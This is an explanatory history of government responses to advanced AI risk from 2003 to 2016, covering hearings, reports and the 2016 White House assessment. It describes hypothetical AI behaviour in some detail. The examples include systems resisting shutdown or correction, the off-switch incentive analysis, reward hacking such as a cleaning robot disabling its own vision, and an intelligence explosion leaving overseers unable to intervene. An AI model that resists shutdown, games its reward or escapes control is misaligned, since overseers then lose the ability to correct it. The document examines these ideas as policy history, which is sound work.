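# Government engagement with advanced AI risk before 2023

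## What governments were asked to judge, and how they respond to a new technology

Between 2016 and 2022, governments in North America, Europe and Asia and several international bodies wrote strategies, ethical principles, inquiry reports and draft laws on artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that tries to automate tasks that need intelligence when people do them. Most of these texts dealt with economic competition, security, jobs and ethics. A few also considered whether later AI systems might exceed human ability and escape human control. Advanced AI risk is the risk of very large harm from systems much more capable than those in use at the time, whether through loss of control, misuse or conflict. It ranges from catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or a major war, to existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of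 humanity's prospects.

### The advances that drew official attention

For decades, programmers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and writing out the rules they used. Machine learning replaces the hand-written rules with data. A practitioner chooses a model (a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers called parameters) and an objective function (a formula that scores the model's results). Training adjusts the parameters to raise the score, and a separate set of test data then shows whether the model works on new cases. US officials could read this account, with two cautions, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House advisory report. Trained models can fail unpredictably, for instance by labelling an image of random noise as a particular object with high confidence. They also often have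 hundreds of millions of parameters, so a person may be able to inspect every number and still not understand why the model works.

Deep learning is machine learning that uses many-layered networks of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. The idea was old, but the hardware to run it at scale was new. In 2012 *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* described a network with 60 million parameters, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses 18.9 percent of the time, considerably better than earlier systems. Progress after that was quick. The National Science and Technology Council reported that the best machine error rate on one measure from the annual ImageNet competition fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015. People make errors about 5 percent of the time on that measure.

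The board game Go reached a much larger audience than image recognition, which had impressed engineers. On 15 March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, won the last game of its match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol and took the series 4–1. Fortune (2016) reported that it had recovered from a major mistake early in that game. In the second game, it had played moves that surprised the expert commentators, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

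South Korea's government was one of the first to respond to AlphaGo with money, reacting within two days, and it treated the matter as a question of industrial strength. The Lifeboat Foundation's *South Korea trumpets $860-million AI fund after AlphaGo 'shock'* (2016) relays a report from the journal Nature that on 17 March the government announced 1 trillion won ($863 million) for AI research over five years, and a research centre with Samsung, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor and the technology firm Naver. Korean industry already thought it was behind, and ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* carried an estimate that the country trailed the leaders in AI by 2.6 years.

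### Narrow AI and AGI

AlphaGo could only play Go. Specialists call such a system narrow AI because it handles one kind of task, such as translating text, recommending products or playing a strategic game. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks", in the wording of the National Science and Technology Council. Superintelligence is a hypothetical system far more capable than people in nearly all cognitive tasks.

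The distinction mattered to officials because success with narrow AI was little guide to how near general AI was. In 2016 each application seemed to need its own methods, and nobody could turn a Go program into a general reasoner. This had begun to change before 2023. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) singles out language models, which learn to predict the next word in a sequence. Earlier models did badly outside the single task they were trained for, but later, larger ones, such as OpenAI's GPT series, were surprisingly general.

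### The argument for advanced AI risk

The argument is that people could lose control of a very capable AI system if its objective contains a mistake, even if the system does not hate people or become conscious. Burden and colleagues trace the argument's development from the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.

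Bostrom's example of a mistake is a superintelligent system told to maximise paperclip production, which turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. Fixing the instruction is hard. If the designers ask for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown, the system can never be fully certain of its count. Each recount makes success slightly more probable, so the system has a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment. Researchers use the word alignment for the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Bostrom argued that more intelligence would not by itself align a system, because skill at prediction and planning can serve any goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis.

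Next comes resistance to correction. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that goes on existing, keeps its goal unchanged and controls more resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro therefore expected goal-seeking systems to develop these tendencies whatever their goal happened to be. An off switch does not obviously solve the problem. Burden and colleagues summarise an analysis by Nate Soares and co-workers of how much value a designer should make the system attach to being switched off:

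- If shutdown is worth too little compared with carrying on, the system has a reason to prevent it.
- If it is worth too much, the system has a reason to behave so badly that its overseers press the button.
- If the designer balances the two so that the system is indifferent, large gambles become attractive, since the system can force a shutdown whenever a gamble turns out poorly.

The last step is that human control falls behind. Good observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". By the time the overseers found the original mistake, they might be unable to stop the system that was acting on it. (The argument survives if progress is gradual, although people would then have longer to notice.)

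Much of the reasoning relies on the questionable assumption that an advanced AI would consistently maximise a single quantity. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously behave that way. General intelligence therefore does not require it. It is still unclear whether general AI systems would do so anyway.

### Who made the case in public, and what the sceptics answered

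*Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014) appeared in the British newspaper The Independent in May 2014. Stephen Hawking was a famous physicist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written a leading AI textbook. They and their colleagues wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes did serious research on the matter. Bostrom's book followed, with praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and brought the subject to a wider public.

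Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that the alarm about AI came from "people who are in tech but not AI". This was only partly true, since *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, listed prominent researchers who shared the concern. Brooks's technical argument was stronger. He argued that deep learning could recognize pictures of cats but gave a machine no understanding of what a cat is, and no goals or intentions. A Roomba does not know that people exist, whereas a malevolent AI would need intentions, an understanding of human motives and the means to act in the physical world. He thought all of that would most likely take centuries.

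Brooks's objection is strong against the idea of malevolent AI, but the argument for AI risk does not assume malevolence, and the objection is weaker against the rest of it. On timing, Brooks relied partly on a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than laypeople, and forecasts clustered 15 to 25 years after the year they were made. He concluded that no one knows when human-level AI will arrive, which makes his own estimate of "centuries" a guess too.

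Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years", and he took this to show that few of them saw a threat. Russell, who had been one of the respondents, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in Dafoe and Russell (2016), *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which, by their account, more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. They saw the danger in deploying something more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, with results that might be irreversible, and their case did not depend on this happening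 soon.

The two camps disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Etzioni himself told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 to 100 years. They disagreed about whether a danger that might be decades away, with no agreed probability, called for work now. It was easier to answer whether the danger was imminent. In September 2016, a 17-member panel convened by Stanford University, including both Brooks and Etzioni, did so in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks et al., 2016). The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Russell could have agreed, since he had never claimed the threat was imminent.

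The reassurance about timing has held up poorly, though officials in 2016 had only the disagreement to judge by. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the 2026 panel in the same Stanford series found that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Stanford HAI, the university institute that administers the series, described a talk on the new findings as being about why the field's insiders had underestimated how far the scaling of AI models would go.

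### The instruments governments use

Governments have a fairly standard set of tools for responding to a technology they do not yet understand, and these tools differ a good deal in what they can require anyone to do.

The lightest response is an advisory report, in which civil servants or outside experts survey a subject for the executive and recommend steps. Such a report can establish common terms and record a considered view, and it costs little, but it binds nobody, and the next administration may ignore it. In a parliamentary inquiry, a committee of legislators picks a question, collects written evidence, examines witnesses in public and publishes conclusions. The committee cannot order ministers to do anything, but it can, in the British system for example, draw out a formal reply, so that the government has to state a position on a matter it might have preferred to avoid.

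An expert commission is a temporary body with a mandate, a deadline and usually a staff. It has more time than a committee of busy legislators, and some commissions even draft laws. Its influence depends heavily on the wording of its mandate, because commissioners told to study competitiveness will mostly study that. A national strategy comes from the government itself and ranks priorities for some years ahead. It shows ministries, funding agencies and companies where the money is likely to go. Some strategies come with a budget, while others do little more than publicize the government's aims.

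Soft law consists of principles, guidelines and recommendations that states or companies endorse but courts do not enforce. Negotiators can agree on it quickly and across borders, partly because signing carries few consequences. Public buyers can still write the principles into contracts, and legislators often borrow definitions that states or companies have already endorsed. A statute creates duties that courts and regulators can enforce, with penalties for those who ignore them. It is slow to pass and amend, and it has to define exactly which systems it covers, which is difficult when the most worrying ones do not exist yet.

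To compile a risk register, officials list the emergencies a country might face, such as floods, pandemics and attacks on the power grid, and estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Departments then use the list to decide what to prepare for. The method suits hazards that have happened before, but it handles poorly a hazard that has never happened and might first happen decades from now, because a register covers only the next few years. Governments partly fill this gap with horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of future threats and opportunities.

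### Four levels of official recognition

It helps to separate four levels of government engagement with a risk: naming it (a mention), judging it (an assessment), promising work on it (a commitment), and assigning staff, money or legal duties to it (an action). The type of document does not show how seriously a government took a risk, because a statute may mention a danger in its preamble without imposing any duty concerning it, while a budget annex may fund a laboratory.

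Suppose the digital ministry of an imaginary small country publishes a paper on AI in 2018. Any of these sentences might appear in it:

| Level | Sentence in the ministry's paper | What the government has done |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | "Some scientists fear that future AI systems could escape human control." | Named the risk without taking a view |
| Assessment | "We consider this very unlikely before 2040, but the damage could exceed that of any pandemic." | Taken a view that others can test and criticise |
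| Commitment | "The government will support research on keeping such systems under control." | Made a promise, so far without money or a date |
| Action | "From January the science agency will spend 4 million a year on this research, and a unit of six will report to the cabinet each spring." | Given named people a budget and a duty |

The levels measure how far a government engaged with a risk, not how alarmed it was. If the ministry had written that loss of control was a fantasy and should not influence policy, that would still count as an assessment, and it would tell us more about official thinking than a mention that expressed concern. Governments also do not always move through the levels in order. The science agency might fund the research because one official found it interesting, with no assessment on file, and such funding can end when that official changes jobs.

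It also matters who is speaking. If a professor tells a parliamentary committee that AI could end the human race, and the committee prints the transcript, only the professor has made the claim. If the committee repeats the warning in its own conclusions, that counts as a mention by the legislature. If it recommends a research programme, the government has made no commitment until a minister accepts the recommendation, and has taken no action until someone funds the programme.

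## Official mentions of machines beyond human ability before 2016

In 2003 the US Congress mentioned AI beyond human ability in a law on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act required the national nanotechnology programme to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns were considered as the technology developed. Congress gave two examples of such concerns, the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and its use to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The Act's official text is on govinfo, the US government's publication site.

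The clause counts as action because it imposed a duty, but it was about the lightest action possible, since a duty to consider something is easy to meet. Lawmakers went from naming the subject to legislating on it without judging how likely such AI was or whether it would do harm.

### The hearing of April 2003

The House Committee on Science had discussed the subject on 9 April 2003, while considering a bill for the same programme. The committee's briefing, printed with the transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), traced the worry to Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had written in Wired magazine in April 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species". The briefing added that many experts thought this better suited to science fiction. The committee's chairman, Sherwood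 Boehlert, said he did not share the "most extravagant fear", that tiny self-copying robots would turn the world into "gray goo".

One of the four witnesses was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had studied technology trends for two decades. He told the committee that information technologies roughly doubled in capability and price-performance every year, and that machines were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each linear dimension every decade. He expected computers of the 2020s to have more computational capacity than the human brain, and researchers to be completing the "reverse engineering" of the brain, which would show them how human intelligence works.

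Kurzweil opposed giving up the research, arguing that a ban would drive it underground. He thought defences could keep pace with the dangers, as they had with computer viruses, which an unregulated industry had kept to a nuisance. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, objected that computer viruses stay inside computer systems, while nanotechnology products would enter human bodies and the biosphere. He wanted small, bounded trials first, so that people could still reverse any harm.

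Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, turned the discussion to machines more intelligent than people. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" and wondered whether the next intelligence would be humanity's offspring, its competitor or a bit of both. He cited the atomic bomb as a precedent, saying that less than a decade had passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt and the need for a system to stop nuclear weapons spreading. He then asked each witness how long nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence greater than any known human's.

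| Witness | Background | Answer | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and software entrepreneur | 26 years | 2029 |
| Vicki Colvin | Chemist, Rice University | 45 years | 2048 |
| Langdon Winner | Political theorist, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | "I hope never" | None |
| Christine Peterson | President of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit | 25 to 30 years | 2028 to 2033 |

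These were hardly forecasts, since Sherman had asked the witnesses to "shout out" a number and to make it long enough that nobody would hold them to it. Colvin said later in the hearing that such possibilities were too distant to study accurately, and that research money should go first to the health effects of materials already in use. Winner objected on different grounds, asking why the public should pay to create a successor to the human species. Kurzweil replied that people would use the technology to enhance themselves, and that no successor species would result.

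Nobody in the discussion raised the possibility of a mistaken objective, on which the argument for AI risk depends. Sherman's "competitor" came closest.

It is not clear who wrote the AI clause. The committee's summary of the House bill as introduced that February listed research on "societal and ethical concerns" but did not mention AI. When the committee met to amend the bill, Sherman and Chris Bell of Texas asked for 5 percent of the research funds to go to societal and ethical questions, according to a newsletter report, *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). At the hearing, Sherman had spoken of two routes to higher intelligence, through human biology and through machines, and the Act's two examples closely match them. He is the most likely source of the wording, but this is only an inference.

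### Whether anyone in government said it earlier

The first official mention came in 2003 at the latest, and possibly earlier. I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, so officials had almost four decades to repeat the idea, and governments funded AI research for much of that time. The National Science Foundation, a US research funder, held a workshop on the social implications of nanotechnology in March 2001, less than a year after Joy's article, and someone may well have raised the idea there. Older parliamentary debates and non-English documents may also contain earlier mentions.

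A keyword search would not settle the matter, because the vocabulary kept changing. A search for "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" would miss Congress's reference to AI that "exceeds human capacity". It would be easier to establish that the Act was the first statute on the subject, since legislatures publish their laws in full, but that too would take a systematic search across many countries. Still, the idea had appeared in a national law by the end of 2003, eleven years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

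### Why the subject arrived with nanotechnology

Joy had treated robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as a single danger, and of the three, only nanotechnology had a bill before the committee. Members also had a practical reason to list people's fears, including those the members did not share. Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, recalled that public distrust had damaged nuclear power, genetically modified food and stem cell therapies. Nick Smith, a Republican from Michigan, hoped that research on societal concerns would weaken the groups calling for a moratorium. A clause about superhuman AI was easy to add and showed that Congress had considered the full range of concerns.

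There was also a technical reason to see superhuman AI as a product of nanotechnology, since Kurzweil expected shrinking components to let machines overtake people. The link had some basis. He pointed out that ordinary electronics already met some definitions of nanotechnology, which covered any device with key features under 100 nanometres. Deep learning did turn out to need powerful chips, though not the map of the brain that he expected researchers to work from.

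AI itself was not an obvious subject for legislation in those years. As late as 2007, congressional staff wrote that AI had made less progress than its strongest proponents expected.

Entering law this way put the clause at a disadvantage, because attention soon settled on a more ordinary hazard, the possible toxicity of very small particles. By 2007 the programme claimed to spend about $35 million on environmental, health and safety research. Its plan for societal work also covered education and the broad social, economic, ethical and legal implications of nanotechnology, a heading wide enough to include superhuman AI but which did not name it. The Act did provide for outside review, and the National Research Council's *Statement of Task* records that Congress ordered an evaluation of the whole programme every three years. But the clause did not assign anyone specifically to study AI.

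The Act's spending authorisations ended with fiscal year 2008, but many of its provisions have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The U.S. Code (2018), the official compilation of federal law, still contained the words about AI exceeding human capacity fifteen years after Congress wrote them.

### A staff economist on the "Singularity"

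In 2007, Joseph Kennedy, an economist on the staff of Congress, wrote *Nanotechnology* for the Joint Economic Committee. The study covered the technology's likely development and federal policy towards it. Kennedy used a leading nanotechnology official's forecast of four generations of products, beginning with passive materials such as those in sunscreen and ending with devices designed molecule by molecule, expected between 2015 and 2020. He added a possible fifth stage, "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)", after which human society would be "incomparably different".

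Kennedy got the mathematics of the idea wrong when he wrote that every exponential curve reaches a point where its growth rate becomes "almost infinite". A quantity that grows exponentially, x(t) = x₀e^(kt), grows at a constant percentage rate and is finite at every date. For a true singularity, the percentage rate has to rise with the quantity. If dx/dt = kx², for example, then x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which goes to infinity at t = 1/(kx₀). Under this equation, a capability that starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 percent a year would grow at 20 percent when it reaches 2 and at 40 percent when it reaches 4. It would become infinite in year ten, although in practice some shortage of materials, energy or time would slow it first.

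The mechanism Kennedy described could in principle produce this faster growth. Computers would speed up scientific discovery until intelligent machines made discoveries "too complex for humans", which is close to Good's intelligence explosion. Kennedy took no position on whether this would happen.

He described Joy's fear that advances in AI would create an intelligence superior to ours, "which may not act solely in our interest". He replied that Joy was probably right about the direction of technology but not about its "evil effects". He argued that the benefits of past technologies had vastly outweighed their dangers, and that society had eventually learned to manage even the worst of them. He also argued that society could not avoid the risk from AI without giving up the benefits of greater automation.

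The historical argument deserves some weight, but it depends on people being able to correct their mistakes. Kennedy made this assumption elsewhere in the study, reasoning that a seriously harmful product quickly draws attention and society can then remove it. That may be true of a sunscreen, but a system that resists being switched off is a different case, which he did not discuss. His point about automation is an argument against a ban, but not against research on keeping such machines under control.

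This was one staff member's assessment, not the judgement of Congress. Representative Jim Saxton released the study as the committee's ranking minority member (Bergeson, 2007, *Joint Economic Committee of Congress Releases a New Study on Nanotechnology*). Kennedy's recommendations covered topics such as product labels and the disclosure of safety tests, and none concerned AI. He also observed that, despite Joy's fears, there was "relatively little serious debate among policymakers" over long-term existential threats.

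### The British Chief Scientific Adviser's report of 2014

In Britain the subject entered through the general question of how a government should handle the risks of innovation. The UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser devoted his annual report for 2014 to that question, and an accompanying volume of evidence included a chapter on existential risk by two Oxford philosophers. (Officials had other reasons to look at AI by then, among them the international talks on autonomous weapons that began that year and the 2013 estimates of how many jobs computers might take over, but those concerned much narrower machines.)

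Beckstead and Ord began *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014) with much the same history as Kennedy. They wrote that average income in the UK had risen more than sevenfold over 150 years and life expectancy had doubled to 80 years, so the benefits of technology had clearly exceeded its harms. They drew a different conclusion, because the most important risks might not have appeared yet, and a society cannot learn by trial and error to manage a risk that would end it.

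They considered human-made dangers more pressing than natural ones, and gave a calculation to show why. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, the probability of surviving this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or about 1.8 percent. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. They repeated the calculation for *Homo erectus*, with a risk of 1 in 5,000 over 18,000 centuries, and put the result below 2 percent. It is actually about 2.7 percent, but the error does not affect the argument. Humans have no comparable record of surviving newly invented technologies.

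Beckstead and Ord used the survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers that Dafoe and Russell would cite two years later, and gave more of its results. The median respondent put a 50 percent chance on machines being able to do most human professions by 2050, and an 8 percent chance on an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity. Beckstead and Ord warned against taking these figures at face value, because only 29 of the 100 had answered and because skill at building AI systems is different from skill at forecasting their social effects.

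The contrary evidence came from a 2009 meeting of about 20 leading researchers, held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The group that discussed long-term outcomes was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, and suggested telling the public how unlikely these were. Beckstead and Ord objected that the organisers had included no one who held these concerns, and that the panel had given no reasons for its scepticism. They concluded that, given the state of expert opinion, nobody could rule out a genuine risk. They called for deeper investigation and asked government to include long-term risks from AI in its horizon scanning.

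Many far-fetched dangers cannot be ruled out, so this is a low standard for taking a risk seriously. The paper relies on the size of the stakes, since even a tiny probability of extinction carries a large expected loss, and limits its argument to risks with "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility". It does not define that baseline, so a minister would have little idea how much to spend. The argument is still strong enough to support horizon scanning, which is cheap.

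The Government Office for Science stated at the front of the volume that the contributions came from outside government and did not represent the policy of any government. The assessment is therefore Beckstead and Ord's, and its publication counts only as an official mention of the subject. Still, the editors chose to give the subject a chapter, which was a more deliberate step than printing a witness's remarks at a hearing. The volume committed no department to the recommendation, and it is unclear whether any adopted it.

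The chapter also contained a case study by two Cambridge researchers, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. It was mostly about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for instance by pumping sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, but it used AI as a comparison. Like geoengineering, AI was unlikely to stay within one country and could put more power into fewer hands. But a government can decide not to alter the climate, at least for the time being. With some other sources of existential risk, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, short-term benefits and commercial pressure would drive development anyway, and the task was to find opportunities to steer it.

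## The White House reports of 2016

In 2016 the US executive branch published its own assessment of the risk from superhuman AI, a subject officials had until then mostly left to witnesses, a staff economist and outside philosophers. The assessment takes up about a page of *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 12 October 2016 by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council's Committee on Technology concluded that AGI was at least decades away and that fears of superintelligence should have little influence on policy for now. In the council's companion *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), however, a government task force asked for research on controlling AI systems that rewrite themselves.

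### Five workshops and a call for comments

On 3 May 2016 the White House announced a new subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the Central Intelligence Agency, and from seven offices of the president's staff. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The subcommittee was to advise on policy, coordinate the agencies and "watch for the arrival of important technology milestones".

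The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then held five public workshops with universities and other partners between 24 May and 7 July. They covered law, social good, emerging topics, safety and control, and economic effects, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. (OSTP's colleagues dealt with automation and jobs in a separate report that December.)

The safety workshop took place in Pittsburgh on 28 June, and its co-host, Carnegie Mellon University, announced 17 technical experts for it. The organisers had ordinary machines in mind, and the event page gave the example of a self-driving vehicle passing through highway roadworks on a rainy night (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016). One speaker, Andrew Moore, the university's dean of computer science, argued that because AI programs were so opaque, the best protection was to list every bad outcome anyone could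 think of and write a test for each. This method can only catch failures that somebody has imagined. The National Science and Technology Council described a photo-captioning model that had done well in testing and then labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla".

Dario Amodei, the first author of a new paper called "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", also spoke. The paper's running example was a cleaning robot, and the council reprinted its list of five problems:

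- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, although it can only occasionally ask people what they have lost.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out mopping techniques, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
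- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

The first two involve the same kind of mistaken objective as Bostrom's paperclip story, on a household scale. The council drew from the workshop the strict rule that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners could not be justifiably confident that it was safe and controllable. Nobody applied this rule to superintelligent systems, although it would seem to prohibit deploying them until someone solved the control problem.

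OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published on 27 June, invited public comment on topics that included safety and control. Responses were due by 22 July and limited to 2,000 words. On 6 September, Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses, which came from individuals, academics, non-profits and companies.

### Research topics from one side, warnings against alarm from the other

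The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* is a selection of the responses that dealt with long-term AI. The selection shows what people argued, but not how common each view was among all 161 responses.

Nick Bostrom replied for the Future of Humanity Institute, his research group at Oxford, with four topics he called "shovel ready". Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also on Amodei's list. The third was interruptibility, which means removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped. The fourth was value learning, in which a system works out what its users want without direct feedback, even when the users are not perfectly rational. Andrew Critch of MIRI thought machine-learning researchers too rarely tried to break their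 own systems, a habit common in computer security. In machine learning it was often quicker to build something and see what happened, and he did not want anyone to approach superintelligent machines that way. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested that public funding could help researchers start on such problems before serious harm occurred.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, told officials that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It did not want governments to curtail research over "false perceptions of threat". But in the same response it called safety research urgent and asked for a funded discipline of AI safety engineering. It also suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could supervise them. Such limits would have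 restricted the technology itself, whereas Bostrom's four topics were all areas of research.

Other sceptics disagreed with Bostrom more completely. Tim Day, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said that fears of rogue AI depended on machines becoming sentient, but the argument for AI risk does not require sentience. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, had a better argument. He advised policymakers to avoid "hyperbolic hypothetical doomsday scenarios" and to intervene only once harm became realistic enough to justify it, according to the official compilation of responses by OSTP (2016). His rule makes sense for harms that grow slowly and in public view. For other harms, it works only if someone is watching and there is enough time left to act.

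Some of the worried respondents worked outside the non-profits concerned with AI risk. Manuel Beltran of the aircraft maker Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". However, the National Science and Technology Council found general agreement among respondents that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time.

### The page on AGI

The committee began by describing a "broad chasm" between narrow AI and AGI. Researchers had tried for decades to reach AGI by expanding narrow systems, with little success. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that AGI would not arrive for at least decades. In a footnote, it noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, which instead took forty.

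The council's own evidence on timing was less settled. The same footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030, only 14 years off, to centuries away. The cover letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. Yet the committee also cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. These judgements are hard to reconcile, because someone who gave human-level AI a 5 percent chance by 2036 and a 50 percent chance by 2040 would have to give it a 45 percent chance of arriving in the four years between. The committee reasonably called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but the main support it gave for its own later date was the field's record of excessive optimism.

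The committee described the intelligence explosion that Good had predicted. It considered this far from certain and perhaps impossible, and noted that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after it passed the human level. In its worst case, machines that people could not understand or control would be able to direct many critical systems, and people might lose control of their future at best and be "extinct at worst".

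The committee attributed this fear to science fiction and to "some influential industry leaders". It attributed a more positive view to "many researchers", who expected AI systems to become helpers and teammates that operate safely and ethically. This contrast was misleading, because researchers at Oxford, MIRI and OpenAI had just written to the White House about long-term control, and they wanted the research to produce exactly such safe helpers.

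The committee concluded that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It considered some attention to the possibility prudent, but said the concerns should not be "the main driver of public policy for AI".

### Would the policies have been the same?

The committee argued that the government did not need to decide whether the fears were true, because for the near to medium term it should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" either way. It said the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

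This reasoning is valid if its premise is true. Let p be the probability that the fears are justified. Let J(a) be the value of a policy a if they are justified, and N(a) its value if they are not. The expected value of the policy is then

p × J(a) + (1 − p) × N(a).

If one policy has both the highest J and the highest N, it has the highest expected value whatever p is, so officials can ignore the dispute about p. But if different policies are best in the two cases, officials need to estimate both p and how bad the harm would be.

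The premise was reasonable for much of the government's daily work in 2016. Aviation officials would have tested drones the same way whether or not AGI posed a distant risk, and reward hacking is worth preventing even in a cleaning robot. An agency that hires AI specialists to regulate cars can also consult them if a more serious risk appears.

Research that takes decades to pay off has to start long before its results are needed. The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan noted that deep learning and the World Wide Web both took more than 30 years of work before they had much effect. If learning to control AGI also took 30 years and AGI arrived in 2040, the work should have begun in 2010. Some of that work would be wasted if the fears were groundless. For example, a proof that a system will keep its values while it rewrites itself is of no use for a program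 that only labels photos.

Even so, a low probability may justify the cost of research. Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme costs $1 billion, that there is a 1 percent chance the fears are justified, and that if they are, the programme reduces the expected loss by 1 percent. The programme pays for itself if the loss is larger than $1 billion ÷ (0.01 × 0.01), or $10 trillion. This is about half of what the US economy produced in 2016, and far less than the loss from human extinction. The result depends heavily on the two percentages, so the government could not avoid estimating them.

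International agreements are also slow, so a government that took the fears about AGI seriously would want to discuss limits, and how to verify them, with its rivals long before anyone could build it. The National Science and Technology Council instead recommended exchanging information and collaborating on research. The AI topics that the State Department expected to watch abroad were privacy, the safety of autonomous vehicles and long-term employment.

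The conflict is clearest over AGI research. The task force included "general-purpose artificial intelligence" among the subjects for long-term federal investment. This was ordinary science funding if the fears were groundless, but if they were justified, the government would at least want to know that research on control was keeping pace before it paid to bring AGI closer. Neither document discusses this, and the mood in the White House favored more AI. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

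The committee had partly hedged its position by using the word "almost" and including longer-term research in its package. But it did not say how much research, and none of its 23 recommendations concerned the control of superintelligent systems. The closest was a call for progress on AI safety engineering, addressed to professional societies rather than federal agencies.

### Milestones on the way to AGI

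The committee did take the possibility of AGI seriously enough to want a warning. At the workshops, officials had asked researchers how a government could recognise that AGI might be approaching, and the answers were of three kinds:

- **Broader tasks:** a single system gradually covers a wider range of less structured work. A robot that did all the routine housecleaning as well as a person would be a milestone.
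- **Unified methods:** one method solves problems that used to need several different ones.
- **Particular technical problems:** researchers solve one of the field's hard problems, above all transfer learning, where a model applies what it has learned to new tasks. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

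The committee's milestones were good guesses. The language models that Burden and colleagues later described as surprisingly general came close to meeting the last two, since training on one task produced systems that could translate and write verse. But the committee did not define how much progress would count as reaching a milestone, or say what the government should do once a system reached one.

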